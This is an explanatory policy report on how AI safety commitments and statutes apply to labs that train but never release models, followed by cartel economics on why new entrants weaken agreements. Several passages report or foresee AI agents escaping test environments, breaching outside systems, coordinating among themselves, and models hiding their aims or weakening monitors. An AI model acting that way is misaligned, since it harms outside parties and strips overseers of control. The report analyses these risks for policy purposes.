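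Sutskever explained at the time that he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", as quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* Trust and safety is the internet industry's name for content moderation. The company is therefore more worried about catastrophes than about offensive answers, and most of the shared agreements have the same focus.

The case for a straight shot, with no releases along the way, is mostly about competition. Suppose a lab has set aside a month for safety tests, and a rival releases a better model in the first week. If the lab has customers, some of them will start to leave, which gives it a reason to cut the tests short. A lab with no customers can finish the tests without that pressure, and it can keep its engineers on research instead of running a service. Rivals also can't train their own models on the answers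 of a model they can't use, so an unreleased model does less to speed up everyone else.

One argument against releasing nothing is that a lab loses outside testing. Customers, researchers and hostile users try things that a model's makers never thought of. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users noticed that it flattered them and encouraged bad ideas, although it had passed the company's own tests. Safe Superintelligence's roughly 50 employees would have to find such faults by themselves. If the company's first product really is a superintelligence, the public will start finding faults only after a superintelligence has been released.

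Outsiders also can't check whether safety is ahead of capabilities, because the company hasn't explained how it would measure either. The lab may face more commercial pressure than it hoped. Some of its investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*.

Sutskever has moved some way towards the critics. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he said even a straight shot would involve releasing the system gradually. He had come to care more about deploying AI step by step and in advance, because people find it hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet. He also said the plan might change if superintelligence proved to be far off. But he still saw the appeal of staying out of the market until the work was ready, and he didn't say when a gradual release would begin.

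### The model that didn't appear

In early August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in Safe Superintelligence, said on a podcast that the lab planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm a16z, wrote that he had just gained access to the most important model release of the year. He didn't name the model, but people online soon connected it with Sutskever, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

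Safe Superintelligence had still released nothing by early December, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). FutureSearch estimates an 8% chance that the lab releases or announces anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that it shows the public nothing before the end of 2028. These are one forecaster's estimates, but more than two years of silence is a good reason to expect more of it. If the lab does release something, it will most likely be a research paper or a demonstration. FutureSearch notes in a related forecast that Sutskever has left open the possibility of publishing safety research while keeping the rest of the lab's work private.

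The rumoured model was supposed to keep learning after its initial training by changing its own weights as it processed new text. No one has confirmed that Safe Superintelligence has built such a model. If it has, a safety test before release would be less useful than usual, because the version people use two months later would differ from the one that passed. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told Globes that constant learning might change the model's nature in unexpected ways.

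### When a duty begins

A *trigger* is an event that makes a duty apply. AI agreements and laws use six main kinds of trigger, and many duties apply only when two have both occurred, such as a large training run and a release.

| Trigger | Example of a duty | Does it apply if the model stays inside the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, companies had to tell the government about very large training runs, including planned ones | Yes, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
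| Size of the training run | California's incident-reporting duty covers developers whose models use more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes |
| Capability found in tests | Seoul signatories must stop developing a model if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds | Yes |
| Internal deployment | Large developers in California must assess the risks of using their own models | Yes |
| Release | Developers in California must publish a report when they offer a new frontier model to others | No |
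| Revenue | The heavier duties in California and Illinois apply above $500 million a year | Only if the company has enough revenue |

*Internal deployment* means using a model inside the company that made it, without releasing it to the public. For example, an engineer who asks an unreleased model to write code for the next model is deploying the unreleased one internally.

Release is a popular trigger for safety commitments partly because it is public. A regulator or journalist can compare the date of a launch with the date of a safety report, as critics did with Grok 4. Outsiders can't easily tell when a lab started training a model or when its staff began to rely on one. A capability trigger is closer to what people worry about, but it depends on the lab to run the tests and report the results honestly.

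### The wording of the agreements

The Seoul commitments have the broadest scope. Signatories agreed to assess risks "before deploying that model or system, and, as appropriate, before and during training", wording partly reproduced in *Big AI companies sign safety pledge* (2024). The words "as appropriate" let a company decide how early to start. But the promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its risks stay above the thresholds applies even if the company releases nothing, and its protections must include security for "unreleased model weights", according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*.

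A Seoul signatory that never released anything would still have to publish a framework, guard its model and stop training if the risks became too high. It is unclear whether "deploy" covers use by a company's own staff, but this matters less because the promise also covers development. Safe Superintelligence is not on the list of signatories in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated on 7 February 2025.

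The Accord is harder to interpret. The Western Journal quotes its phrase "training and deploying frontier models". Read strictly, the "and" excludes a company that trains such models but doesn't deploy them.

For a company that has signed, the Accord's commitments probably apply before release. Its controls have to operate "during training and deployment", and the signatories also promise to stop their models from hacking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links this promise to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models reached outside systems during tests. It would make little sense to respond to accidents in testing with a duty that began only at release. A closed lab that hasn't signed has more use for the strict reading, under which the commitments begin at release, because it could say that the Accord's standard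 isn't meant for companies like it.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU, and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, the duties also don't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A lab that used a secret model only for research therefore probably wouldn't have these duties, though it might if it used the model to run a service for European customers.

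The EU code of practice applies earlier in a model's life. Its signatories promise to manage risks over the model's entire life cycle, with lighter tests at set points during development. They also promise to use the results to decide whether to proceed with "the development, the making available on the market ...". But companies sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and if a model will never be on the European market, the regulator has little reason under the Act to ask about it. The code therefore works much less well for a company that may never sell its model than for one that trains a model to sell it.

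OpenAI and Anthropic have both gone further than the European rules in their own safety frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. For the next level, "Critical", it also promised safeguards during development, so the duty doesn't depend on a launch. The framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they are a big enough advance on earlier systems. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, usually with tools such as a web browser.)

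In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It also had to check whether a model needed a full assessment when the model's effective computing power, which accounts for better methods, had grown fourfold since the last assessment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and weakened the promise not to train or deploy. But the policy still has a trigger, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", that doesn't require a release, because a model that no customer has ever used could speed up research that much. In November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of such progress, according to Zvi in the newsletter *AI #193*.

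### The line that statutes draw

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has two tiers. The lower tier covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if the developer hasn't released the model or earned anything from it. The upper tier covers developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including the revenue of companies that control them or that they control. xAI can therefore reach the upper tier through SpaceX's revenue, but a minority investment from Nvidia wouldn't normally put Safe Superintelligence there.

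Most of the duties on internal use are in the upper tier. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. These are good rules for a secret model, but a lab without sales doesn't have to follow them.

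The lower tier has three duties that can apply without a release:

- The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or about how it manages them.
- It must not punish or silence certain employees who report a catastrophic danger.

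The rule about statements could eventually matter for Safe Superintelligence. Its promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities is only a plan, and the company has no customers to mislead. But if it trained a model above California's threshold and told the public that its safety work was ahead, knowing that it was not, the statement might break the law. Even then, the law's own fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers.

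Illinois' SB 315 also reserves its heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Legislators sensibly use this kind of limit to spare university groups and ten-person start-ups from spending their budgets on compliance, and a company with that much revenue can clearly afford a safety team. But revenue is a poor guide to what a neolab can afford, since investors may give it billions of dollars before it sells anything.

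American policy has previously used triggers earlier than release. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have required developers, before training began, to have a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. It would have applied to very large models that cost more than $100 million to train, regardless of their developers' revenue. Biden's executive order also had no revenue limit. The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026 takes place before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026), so a lab that plans no release has nothing to submit.

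### One unreleased model under every text

Suppose a lab in California has no revenue, trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and uses it only for its own research. That is three times California's compute threshold, thirty times the EU's, and about twenty times the estimated compute for the initial training of Reflection's Beam.

Such a lab could easily exist. The training would take about five weeks on 100,000 chips like Reflection's, at the same efficiency. At $5 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $420 million, about 5% of what Safe Superintelligence has reportedly raised. There is no public evidence that Safe Superintelligence has trained a model of this size, but it could pay for one without selling anything.

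| Text | Duties if the lab has signed | Duties if it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Protect the model weights; testing is due before release, so it never falls due | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publish a framework with thresholds; protect the weights; stop development if it can't keep risks below the thresholds | None |
| EU AI Act and code (2025) | Probably none unless it plans to put the model on the European market | None under the code; the Act applies in the same way |
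| US testing agreements | Probably none before it plans a release, unless its own agreement goes further | None |
| The Accord (2026) | Controls during training, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | None |
| Paris Call (2026) | Work on a common framework for evaluations; unclear whether an unreleased model needs one | None |
| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | Test dangerous capabilities rigorously, with no set date or method | None |
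| California's SB 53 | Report critical incidents; don't mislead the public about catastrophic risks; don't punish whistleblowers | The same |
| Illinois' SB 315 | None of the heavier duties | The same |

The entry for the testing agreements is uncertain because each company has its own agreement. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that the government's testing centre plans "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research". Research on an unreleased model could count as targeted research if the lab agreed to it.

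Signing Seoul or the Accord would make a large difference on paper but a smaller one in practice, because outsiders might not know that the model exists. A signatory has to publish its framework, but it doesn't have to announce every model it trains. If the model crossed a threshold and the lab kept going, the public would probably learn of it only from an employee, an investor or an accident. California's whistleblower protection may therefore be the most useful duty in the last column, though it only helps if someone decides to speak.

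A lab that releases nothing couldn't join the Frontier Model Forum, because members must deploy frontier models as well as build them. It would therefore miss the warnings that members share.

California's reporting duty also has a gap. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires that someone is hurt or that a catastrophic risk causes harm. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls outside a test, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the lab's model broke into another company's servers and copied some files without hurting anyone, the lab might reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report under this law.

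Ordinary law would still apply to the break-in. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had failed to adequately contain experimental AI systems, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI disputes the allegations. If the state wins, closed labs will have a reason to contain their models whether or not they have signed a safety agreement. But a lawsuit like this comes after the harm, and only if the victim or the state finds out whose model caused it.

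### What can go wrong before release

The main work on this problem is *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They argue that companies will want to use their best models internally first, especially to speed up AI research, and that outsiders may know very little about this use. They describe two main ways this could end badly.

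In one scenario, people lose control of the research. A company lets a model write code, run experiments and help train its successor. If the model has aims its makers didn't intend, it could pass them on to the successor, hide evidence of them or weaken the systems that monitor it. The next model is then more capable and harder to check, and does a larger share of the work. Several rounds could pass before any launch, so a test just before release would come too late.

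In the other scenario, the model does what the company wants, and the danger comes from the company. A small group could gain research, hacking or persuasion abilities that nobody else has, without the public or the government noticing. Stix and colleagues therefore want safety frameworks to cover internal use, with rules about which staff and systems may use a model and for what. They also want companies to share some information with governments. They point out that industries handling dangerous chemicals, germs or nuclear material have to follow safety rules long before they sell a product.

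Both scenarios are forecasts, and the report can't show how likely they are. It came out in April 2025, when there was little public evidence of an unreleased model doing harm outside the company that made it, but more has emerged since. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the company's test environment and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that the agents had found one another and coordinated, which surprised Altman. Mascellino notes that by September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems from test environments without permission.

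These incidents support part of Apollo's argument by showing that a model can affect outsiders before anyone outside the company is allowed to use it, and that experienced developers can fail to contain one. They don't show a model corrupting its successor or a company secretly gathering power. They also came from large labs that run many tests and that told the public what happened. A lab that publishes nothing could have had a similar incident without the public knowing.

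Some incumbents now want the law to cover development before release. On 30 November 2026, Amodei asked Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train future ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wants the government to be able to halt the development of a model that is too powerful to contain easily. Neither proposal depends on release, so both could cover Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such rules because they would slow its rivals too, but it had also decided to delay the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks, without requiring its rivals to do the same.

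### Does a small closed lab expose fewer people?

A defender of the straight shot can reply that rules should focus on companies whose models reach many people. If a lab has 50 employees and no customers, no stranger can ask its model for help with a weapon, and no teenager can become dependent on it. On this view, it is reasonable for OpenAI to have more duties than Safe Superintelligence.

The reply is right about misuse by the public. Hostile users sometimes get past the safeguards on even well-protected models, and a popular model faces a huge number of attempts. Outsiders get no help from a model they can't access. Release can also be irreversible if the developer publishes the weights, whereas a lab that releases nothing can still delete its model.

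The risk of theft is harder to assess. A small lab has fewer employees who could leak the weights or lose a password, but it also has fewer people to guard them. A lab's lack of customers won't deter a state that wants a frontier model. Safe Superintelligence hasn't published an account of its security. If someone stole the weights, the number of people put at risk would not depend on the size of the lab.

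The reply is weakest on loss of control. The agents that got into Hugging Face's systems needed a way out of the test environment and enough skill to use it, but they didn't need customers. The risk depends on what the model can do, how many copies are running, which tools and networks they can reach, and how closely people watch them. A lab with 50 employees and a very large number of chips may have many more agents than people to supervise them.

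The capability of the closed lab's model also matters, and the defender has a better argument on this point. FutureSearch doesn't expect Safe Superintelligence to have a frontier-class model until around April 2031. If that is right, the lab's models are currently less dangerous than those of several companies that have signed all the safety agreements, and strict duties on it would achieve little for now. But nobody outside the lab and its investors has much evidence about its progress, and a duty that begins only at release wouldn't produce any.

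Safe Superintelligence could provide some evidence without giving up its strategy. TheWrap reports that in November 2026, OpenAI announced it was bringing in outside researchers, including teams from METR and Apollo Research, to evaluate the safety of its models. Safe Superintelligence could let a similar team test a model in its offices and publish a short conclusion, without selling access or revealing how the model works. It has already shown its secret research to Nvidia to raise money.

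## Why does entry weaken an agreement, according to economic theory?

An agreement that nobody can enforce in court lasts only while each member expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. New firms weaken it by reducing the future gains that members expect from keeping it, and the expectation of entry can have this effect years before any new firm arrives. Economists developed this reasoning for cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Much of it applies to safety agreements, but not all of it, because a lab outside the agreement still faces the danger that the members are trying to reduce.

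### The basic bargain

Suppose four firms sell identical goods and agree on a high price. Together they earn $120 million a year, or $30 million each. Any of them could undercut the others by a cent and take the whole $120 million for a year. The others would then cut their prices too, and none of them would make more than a normal profit again.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much a firm values future profit. Economists measure this with a *discount factor*, *d*, which is what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to the firm today. If *d* is 0.9, next year's $30 million is worth $27 million now and the following year's is worth $24.3 million. Including this year's $30 million, the endless series is worth 30/(1 − 0.9), or $300 million. That is more than the single payment of $120 million from cheating, so the firm keeps the agreement.

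For *n* equal firms with a joint profit of *P* per period, keeping the agreement pays if

(*P*/*n*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *P*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives this condition. It assumes that the firms have identical costs, notice cheating after one period and respond with a permanent price war. *P* cancels out, so a richer market doesn't make the agreement safer. The number of firms matters a lot, because each firm in a larger group has a smaller share to protect and more of its rivals' sales to take.

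### Adding a chance of entry

Now suppose that in every period there is a chance *h* that a newcomer arrives and ends the agreement for good. A member will get next period's profit only if the agreement survives, so the condition becomes

*d*(1 − *h*) ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

If *h* is 0.2, each of the four firms values its future in the agreement at 30/(1 − 0.72), or about $107 million, instead of $300 million. Each would then rather take $120 million this year and let the agreement collapse. The expectation of entry is enough to cause this, even though nobody has entered yet and perhaps nobody will for years.

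| Number of firms | Lowest *d* that sustains the agreement | Highest *h* it survives if *d* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0 |

A newcomer that stays for only one period weakens an agreement less than one that ends it permanently. With two firms and a 20% chance of entry, the agreement can hold only if *d* is at least 0.56 in the first case and 0.63 in the second.

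A breakthrough by a member can have the same effect as entry. Ivaldi and colleagues model two firms, one of which might make an innovation that drives the other out of the market, and get the same formula with the chance of innovation in place of *h*. Frontier AI plausibly has both problems. With a 5% chance of entry and a 10% chance of a decisive breakthrough in each period, a *d* of 0.9 falls to about 0.77, which is high enough to sustain an agreement among four firms but not six.

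### How long is a period?

The formula measures time in periods, which have no fixed length. *When Does New Entry Deter Collusion* (Simpson, 1994), a working paper by an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, defines a period as the time it takes to discover that someone has cheated and to punish them. This might take a few days if a shop posts its prices, but it can take years if the cheating consists of secret research.

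The time it takes to catch and punish a cheat makes a large difference when entry is fast. Suppose a newcomer capable of ending the agreement arrives once every two years on average, and firms value next year's profit at 90% of this year's. Under the formula, at most two firms can sustain an agreement if catching and punishing a cheat takes a year, three if it takes six months, and seven if it takes three months.

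In one of Simpson's hypothetical cases, a few high-tech firms agree to limit the development of new products, and everyone expects effective entry in four years. If a member could work on a better product for two years before the others found out, only two periods would remain, and Simpson thinks the agreement would probably fail. AI labs that promised to slow down training would be in a similar position, because outsiders can see a release but not a training run.

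A known end date weakens an agreement even more. Nobody can be punished later for cheating in the last period, so everyone cheats then. Because everyone expects this, they have no reason to cooperate in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In practice, people cooperate for longer than this theory predicts. In an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker, described by Simpson, people played 25 games of ten rounds each. They generally cooperated until near the end of a game, but they learned to stop earlier. On average, they planned to defect in round 9.2 of the thirteenth game and round 7.4 of the twenty-fifth. Simpson concludes that collusion is unlikely with one or two periods left and difficult with three to five, though he acknowledges that these games are much simpler than real markets.

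### Catching a cheat

The basic model assumes that members notice cheating, but the economist George Stigler thought detecting it was the main obstacle to collusion. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), he assumed that firms want to collude but argued that a member who cuts prices secretly earns more than one who conforms, and that the others can usually detect the cuts only from the customers they lose.

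But firms also lose customers for innocent reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game of dice. If you expect to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and lose 20, you may just be unlucky. If you lose 400 out of 1,000 when you expected to lose 300, the die is probably loaded.

Stigler calculated how many extra sales a firm could win by secretly cutting prices without arousing suspicion. He assumed that all sellers were the same size, that all buyers were the same size, and that most buyers returned to their usual supplier. The number of sales a firm could take from each rival hardly depended on how many rivals it had, so the total it could gain grew roughly in proportion to the number of rivals. With 100 buyers who return 95% of the time, a firm could take about 4% of its normal sales from each rival. That adds up to about 17% in a market of five sellers and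 38% in a market of ten.

A newcomer weakens an agreement even if it joins, because every member then has one more rival whose customers it could take by cheating. Entry also makes cheating harder to detect, since a member that loses customers can't easily tell whether another member cheated or the newcomer had a better product.

Uncertainty can cause price wars even if every firm keeps to the agreement. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues borrow from later work on Stigler's problem, demand sometimes vanishes for a period, and a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether it was cheated or unlucky. The firms have to start a price war in both cases, because otherwise cheats would always blame bad luck. If demand vanishes 20% of the time, two firms need a *d* of at least 0.63 to sustain the agreement, instead of 0.5.

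Stigler noted that governments, unlike most buyers, open sealed bids in public, which makes it nearly impossible for a seller to cut prices secretly. He predicted that collusion would work better against buyers who fully report the prices they are offered. An external auditor could make violations of a safety agreement similarly hard to hide, provided all the auditors measure the same things and publish what they find.

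### Why firms stay outside

Better policing of an agreement doesn't help if firms won't sign it. Selten (1973), in *A simple model of imperfect competition*, assumed that nobody can break a cartel agreement, which removes the policing problem. In his model, identical firms first decide, separately and freely, whether to take part in bargaining. Those that do can agree on binding limits to their output. Every firm, inside or outside the agreement, then decides how much to sell. Costs and demand are linear.

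Selten found that firms cooperate when there are fewer than five of them and mostly don't when there are more. If all *n* firms join a cartel, each gets 1/*n* of the monopoly profit. If one stays out while the others restrict their output, it gets a quarter of the monopoly profit, however many members the cartel has. With a monopoly profit of $120 million, the outsider gets $30 million. A member of a four-firm cartel gets the same, so it has no reason to leave, but a member of a six-firm cartel gets only $20 million. Four of the six firms could still form a cartel without the other two, but each would earn only about 2% more than with no cartel.

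d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, give a more hopeful result. In their model, a cartel sets the price and the outsiders, who are too small to set prices themselves, sell as much as they like at that price. All firms have the same rising costs, and members can't pay one another to stay. Outsiders always earn more than members because they enjoy the high price without cutting their output.

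A firm that leaves a cartel may end up worse off, because its departure weakens the cartel and lowers the price. d'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel *internally stable* if no member would gain by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would gain by joining. They prove that with a finite number of identical firms, at least one size of cartel is always stable in both senses. With infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel is stable, because one departure doesn't affect the price.

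But the stable cartel can be very small. In the worked example, it has three members whenever the market has at least four firms. With six firms, a cartel of all six would raise everyone's profit by 33% over open competition. The stable cartel of three raises its members' profits by only 7% and the outsiders' by 14%. If a fourth firm joined, its gain would fall from 14% to 12.5%, so it stays out.

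In this model, an agreement can survive even if some firms stay outside it. A small group may keep cooperating because its members benefit, though it achieves a fraction of what the whole industry could. But the model assumes a fixed number of firms and covers a single moment, so it can't show what happens as new firms keep entering.

### Is a safety agreement like a cartel?

Cartels and safety agreements have the same basic problem, since each member gives something up and some of the benefit goes to firms that don't. Members of a cartel limit output to raise the price, which harms their customers. Members of a safety agreement hold back a model, or spend money on tests, to make a disaster less likely, which benefits nearly everyone, including their rivals.

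A company outside the agreement gains when the members slow down, since it can take their customers and hire researchers who are tired of waiting. But unlike a firm outside a cartel, it also loses by not joining, because its own carelessness adds to a risk it shares. If any lab causes a catastrophe, the outsider's staff and investors suffer with everyone else, and after a smaller accident it would face the same public anger and new regulations as the members.

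For a company counting only its own money, the gain can easily be larger. Reflection, for example, has a $25 billion valuation and a computing bill of $300 million every two months. If a two-month delay for testing cost that much, it would be worth the money only if it reduced the chance of losing the whole company by at least 1.2 percentage points. The people who run the lab presumably value their lives too, and might accept the delay for a smaller reduction. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who have no say in the decision.

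The economist Scott Barrett studied a closer parallel in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Countries that cut pollution bear the cost themselves, while every country breathes the cleaner air. Barrett assumed that countries are identical, that signatories choose their cuts jointly while the others respond in their own interest, and that any country may join or leave. He used the same test of stability as d'Aspremont and colleagues. He found that many countries would sign only when full cooperation would achieve little more than each country acting alone, and that very few would stay in when it would achieve a lot more.

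A simplified version with six labs shows why. Suppose that each unit of effort one lab puts into safety is worth 1 to each of the six, and that a lab's cost is half the square of its effort. Acting alone, each lab puts in 1 unit and gets a net benefit of 5.5. If all six cooperate, each puts in 6 units and gets 18. But the largest stable agreement has only three members, who get 7.5 each while the outsiders get 11.5. An outsider that joined would get only 10. Different cost and benefit curves could change the size of the stable agreement, but labs would still be tempted to stay out.

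The existing AI agreements fit this pattern fairly well. Sixteen companies signed at Seoul and four more joined later, but each could choose its own thresholds, and the Accord that six rivals signed in a single day has none. Haste or politics could also explain the weak wording, so this doesn't prove Barrett right, but it suggests that a long list of signatories is poor evidence of a demanding agreement.

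Punishment also works differently in a safety agreement than in a price agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that retaliation must hurt the cheat enough to deter it, and that the other firms must find it worthwhile to carry out. A price war meets the first condition and at least lowers prices for customers. If five labs respond to a careless sixth by becoming careless themselves, they increase the danger to themselves and everyone else. A sensible lab may not want to retaliate this way, and a rival that knows this has less to fear. Safety agreements therefore need other penalties, such as bad publicity, lost contracts or exclusion from shared warnings.

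The same difference gives members a reason to keep to the agreement when another member defects. Suppose each of six labs has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year if it is careless and a 0.5% chance if it is careful. The total risk is about 3% if all six are careful, 4.4% if one is careless and 11.4% if all are. The five careful labs still prevent most of the danger, whereas one determined price-cutter may eliminate a cartel's profits. This reasoning assumes that the risks add up across labs. If the risk comes only from the first lab to build some decisive system, and that lab is the careless one, the other labs' care does not reduce it.

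### More teams in a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled that second case in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, which is partly luck, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, which is the worst outcome for everyone. *Enmity*, *e*, measures how much a team dislikes losing to a rival. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

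In the simplest version, no team knows its own skill or any other team's. Skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *m*, so a large *m* means that ability matters more than cutting corners. Each team then chooses a safety level of *m*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. If *m* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, two competing teams both take full precautions. With four teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. With six, each chooses 0.33, which means a two-in-three chance of disaster.

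The formula shows why the number of teams matters, even though these percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win, so they have less to lose by taking risks. The formula also suggests two ways to compensate for entry. One is to reduce the enmity between teams, since halving it has the same effect as halving their number. The other is to make skill count for more, which allows the field to hold more teams safely.

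An extra team can slightly reduce the danger if teams know their own skill and care little about losing. The winner of a larger field is likely to be more skilled, so it can be more cautious and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows exactly how far ahead a rival is also knows how much safety it must give up to win. The information that holds an agreement together in Stigler's theory is about whether the other members are keeping their promises. An auditor could report that a lab had run its tests properly without revealing how capable its next model is.

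The model has no repeated play and no agreement, so it describes what teams would do if an agreement failed or never existed. It also assumes a single winner, whereas at least three companies have kept trading places near the top of the AI rankings. The less winner-takes-all the competition is, the better the repeated game describes it.

### When an agreement can survive entry

In some models, firms keep colluding even though newcomers are free to enter. Joseph Harrington studied one way this can happen in *Collusion and Predation under (Almost) Free Entry* (1989). As the title suggests, incumbents discourage newcomers by threatening a price war. Entry has to cost at least a little, so that a newcomer has something to lose by trying. Harrington (2004) described this line of work as being about how a cartel can raise prices without attracting entry.

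In *Sustainable Collusion in Oligopoly with Free Entry*, Friedman and Thisse (1994) model incumbents that collude without keeping newcomers out. In their basic model, the firms are alike and sell the same product, and entry stops once there are as many firms as the market could support under ordinary competition. A newcomer at first earns little more than it would without collusion, and only eventually earns as much as the others. Because its early profits are so small, the incumbents can keep some of the gains from colluding.

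A safety agreement can't easily copy Harrington's threat, because in AI the equivalent of a price war might be a race. Admitting newcomers gradually is more promising. Members could share basic warnings with a newcomer immediately and more sensitive findings after it had kept its promises for a year. This would work only if the newcomer wanted that information.

The way incumbents punish each other also affects how they cope with expected entry. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* (Correia-da-Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos, 2014) studies a growing market that will eventually attract a new firm. It finds that collusion is easier to sustain before entry than after if firms use the best possible punishments, but not if they use the permanent price war assumed in the formulas above. The price war changes the result partly because it makes the market less attractive and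 so delays the newcomer's arrival.

Entry can occasionally help sustain an agreement. In *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2017), firms can go bankrupt, and their financial strength varies by chance. Under some conditions, if no new firms can enter, patient firms fight a price war until at most one is left. The possibility of entry may make collusion easier, presumably because driving out every rival is worth less if new ones will replace them. Similarly, an AI company that hopes to outspend all its competitors and then relax might find an agreement more attractive if well-funded newcomers keep arriving.

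Taken together, the models suggest that entry needn't break a safety agreement under any of these conditions:

- Members can detect and answer a broken promise much faster than new labs reach the frontier.
- The newcomer is too far behind to take many customers or to add much to the risk.
- The restraint mostly pays for itself, for example because customers want tested models.
- The newcomer joins, and expects to gain more by staying in than by leaving.

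The third condition offers only limited reassurance. A lab that would run two weeks of tests anyway will still run them when newcomers arrive, but it doesn't need an agreement to do so. An agreement adds something only when it requires more than that, say two months of tests, and entry threatens the extra six weeks.

The fourth greatly changes the results. With *d* at 0.9, four firms will abandon their agreement now if there is a 20% chance per period that a newcomer will end it. If every newcomer joins instead, the agreement can grow to ten members before cheating becomes more profitable than complying. But as it grows, it can tolerate less risk that the next newcomer will refuse to join and end it. The limit is a 7% chance per period with six members and only about 1% with nine.

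## What happened to past agreements when new firms entered?

New firms have ended many agreements among established ones, though usually only after several years. Members have often preserved an agreement by letting the newcomer join. Most of the evidence comes from cartels, because safety agreements are too recent to have much of a record.

### How long cartels lasted and what ended them

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews a wide range of cartel studies. In the larger samples, the average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years. The paper also collects case studies of 19 industries, from Swedish beer to diamonds, in which firms had formed cartels 50 times. These cartels lasted 14 years on average, but the median was only six, because a few durable cartels pulled up the average. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown,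 while several others barely got started.

Entry was the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of the 50 episodes in the case studies. Cheating by members, which economists since Stigler have mostly worried about, was the main cause in only three. Cheating looks more important in the older samples that the survey compares, which are shown in the first four rows of the table.

| International cartels, unless stated | Number | Ended by entry or substitutes | Ended by cheating |
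|---|---|---|---|
| 1819–1964, first sample | 23 | 26% | 44%, with disagreements |
| 1819–1964, second sample | 29 | 41% | 59%, with disagreements |
| 1888–1984 | 54 | 33% | 33%, with disagreements |
| 1920–1939 | 71 | 15% | 24%, with disagreements |
| Case studies, national and international | 50 | Just over a third | 6% |
| Convicted since 1990 | 81 | 9% | 7% |

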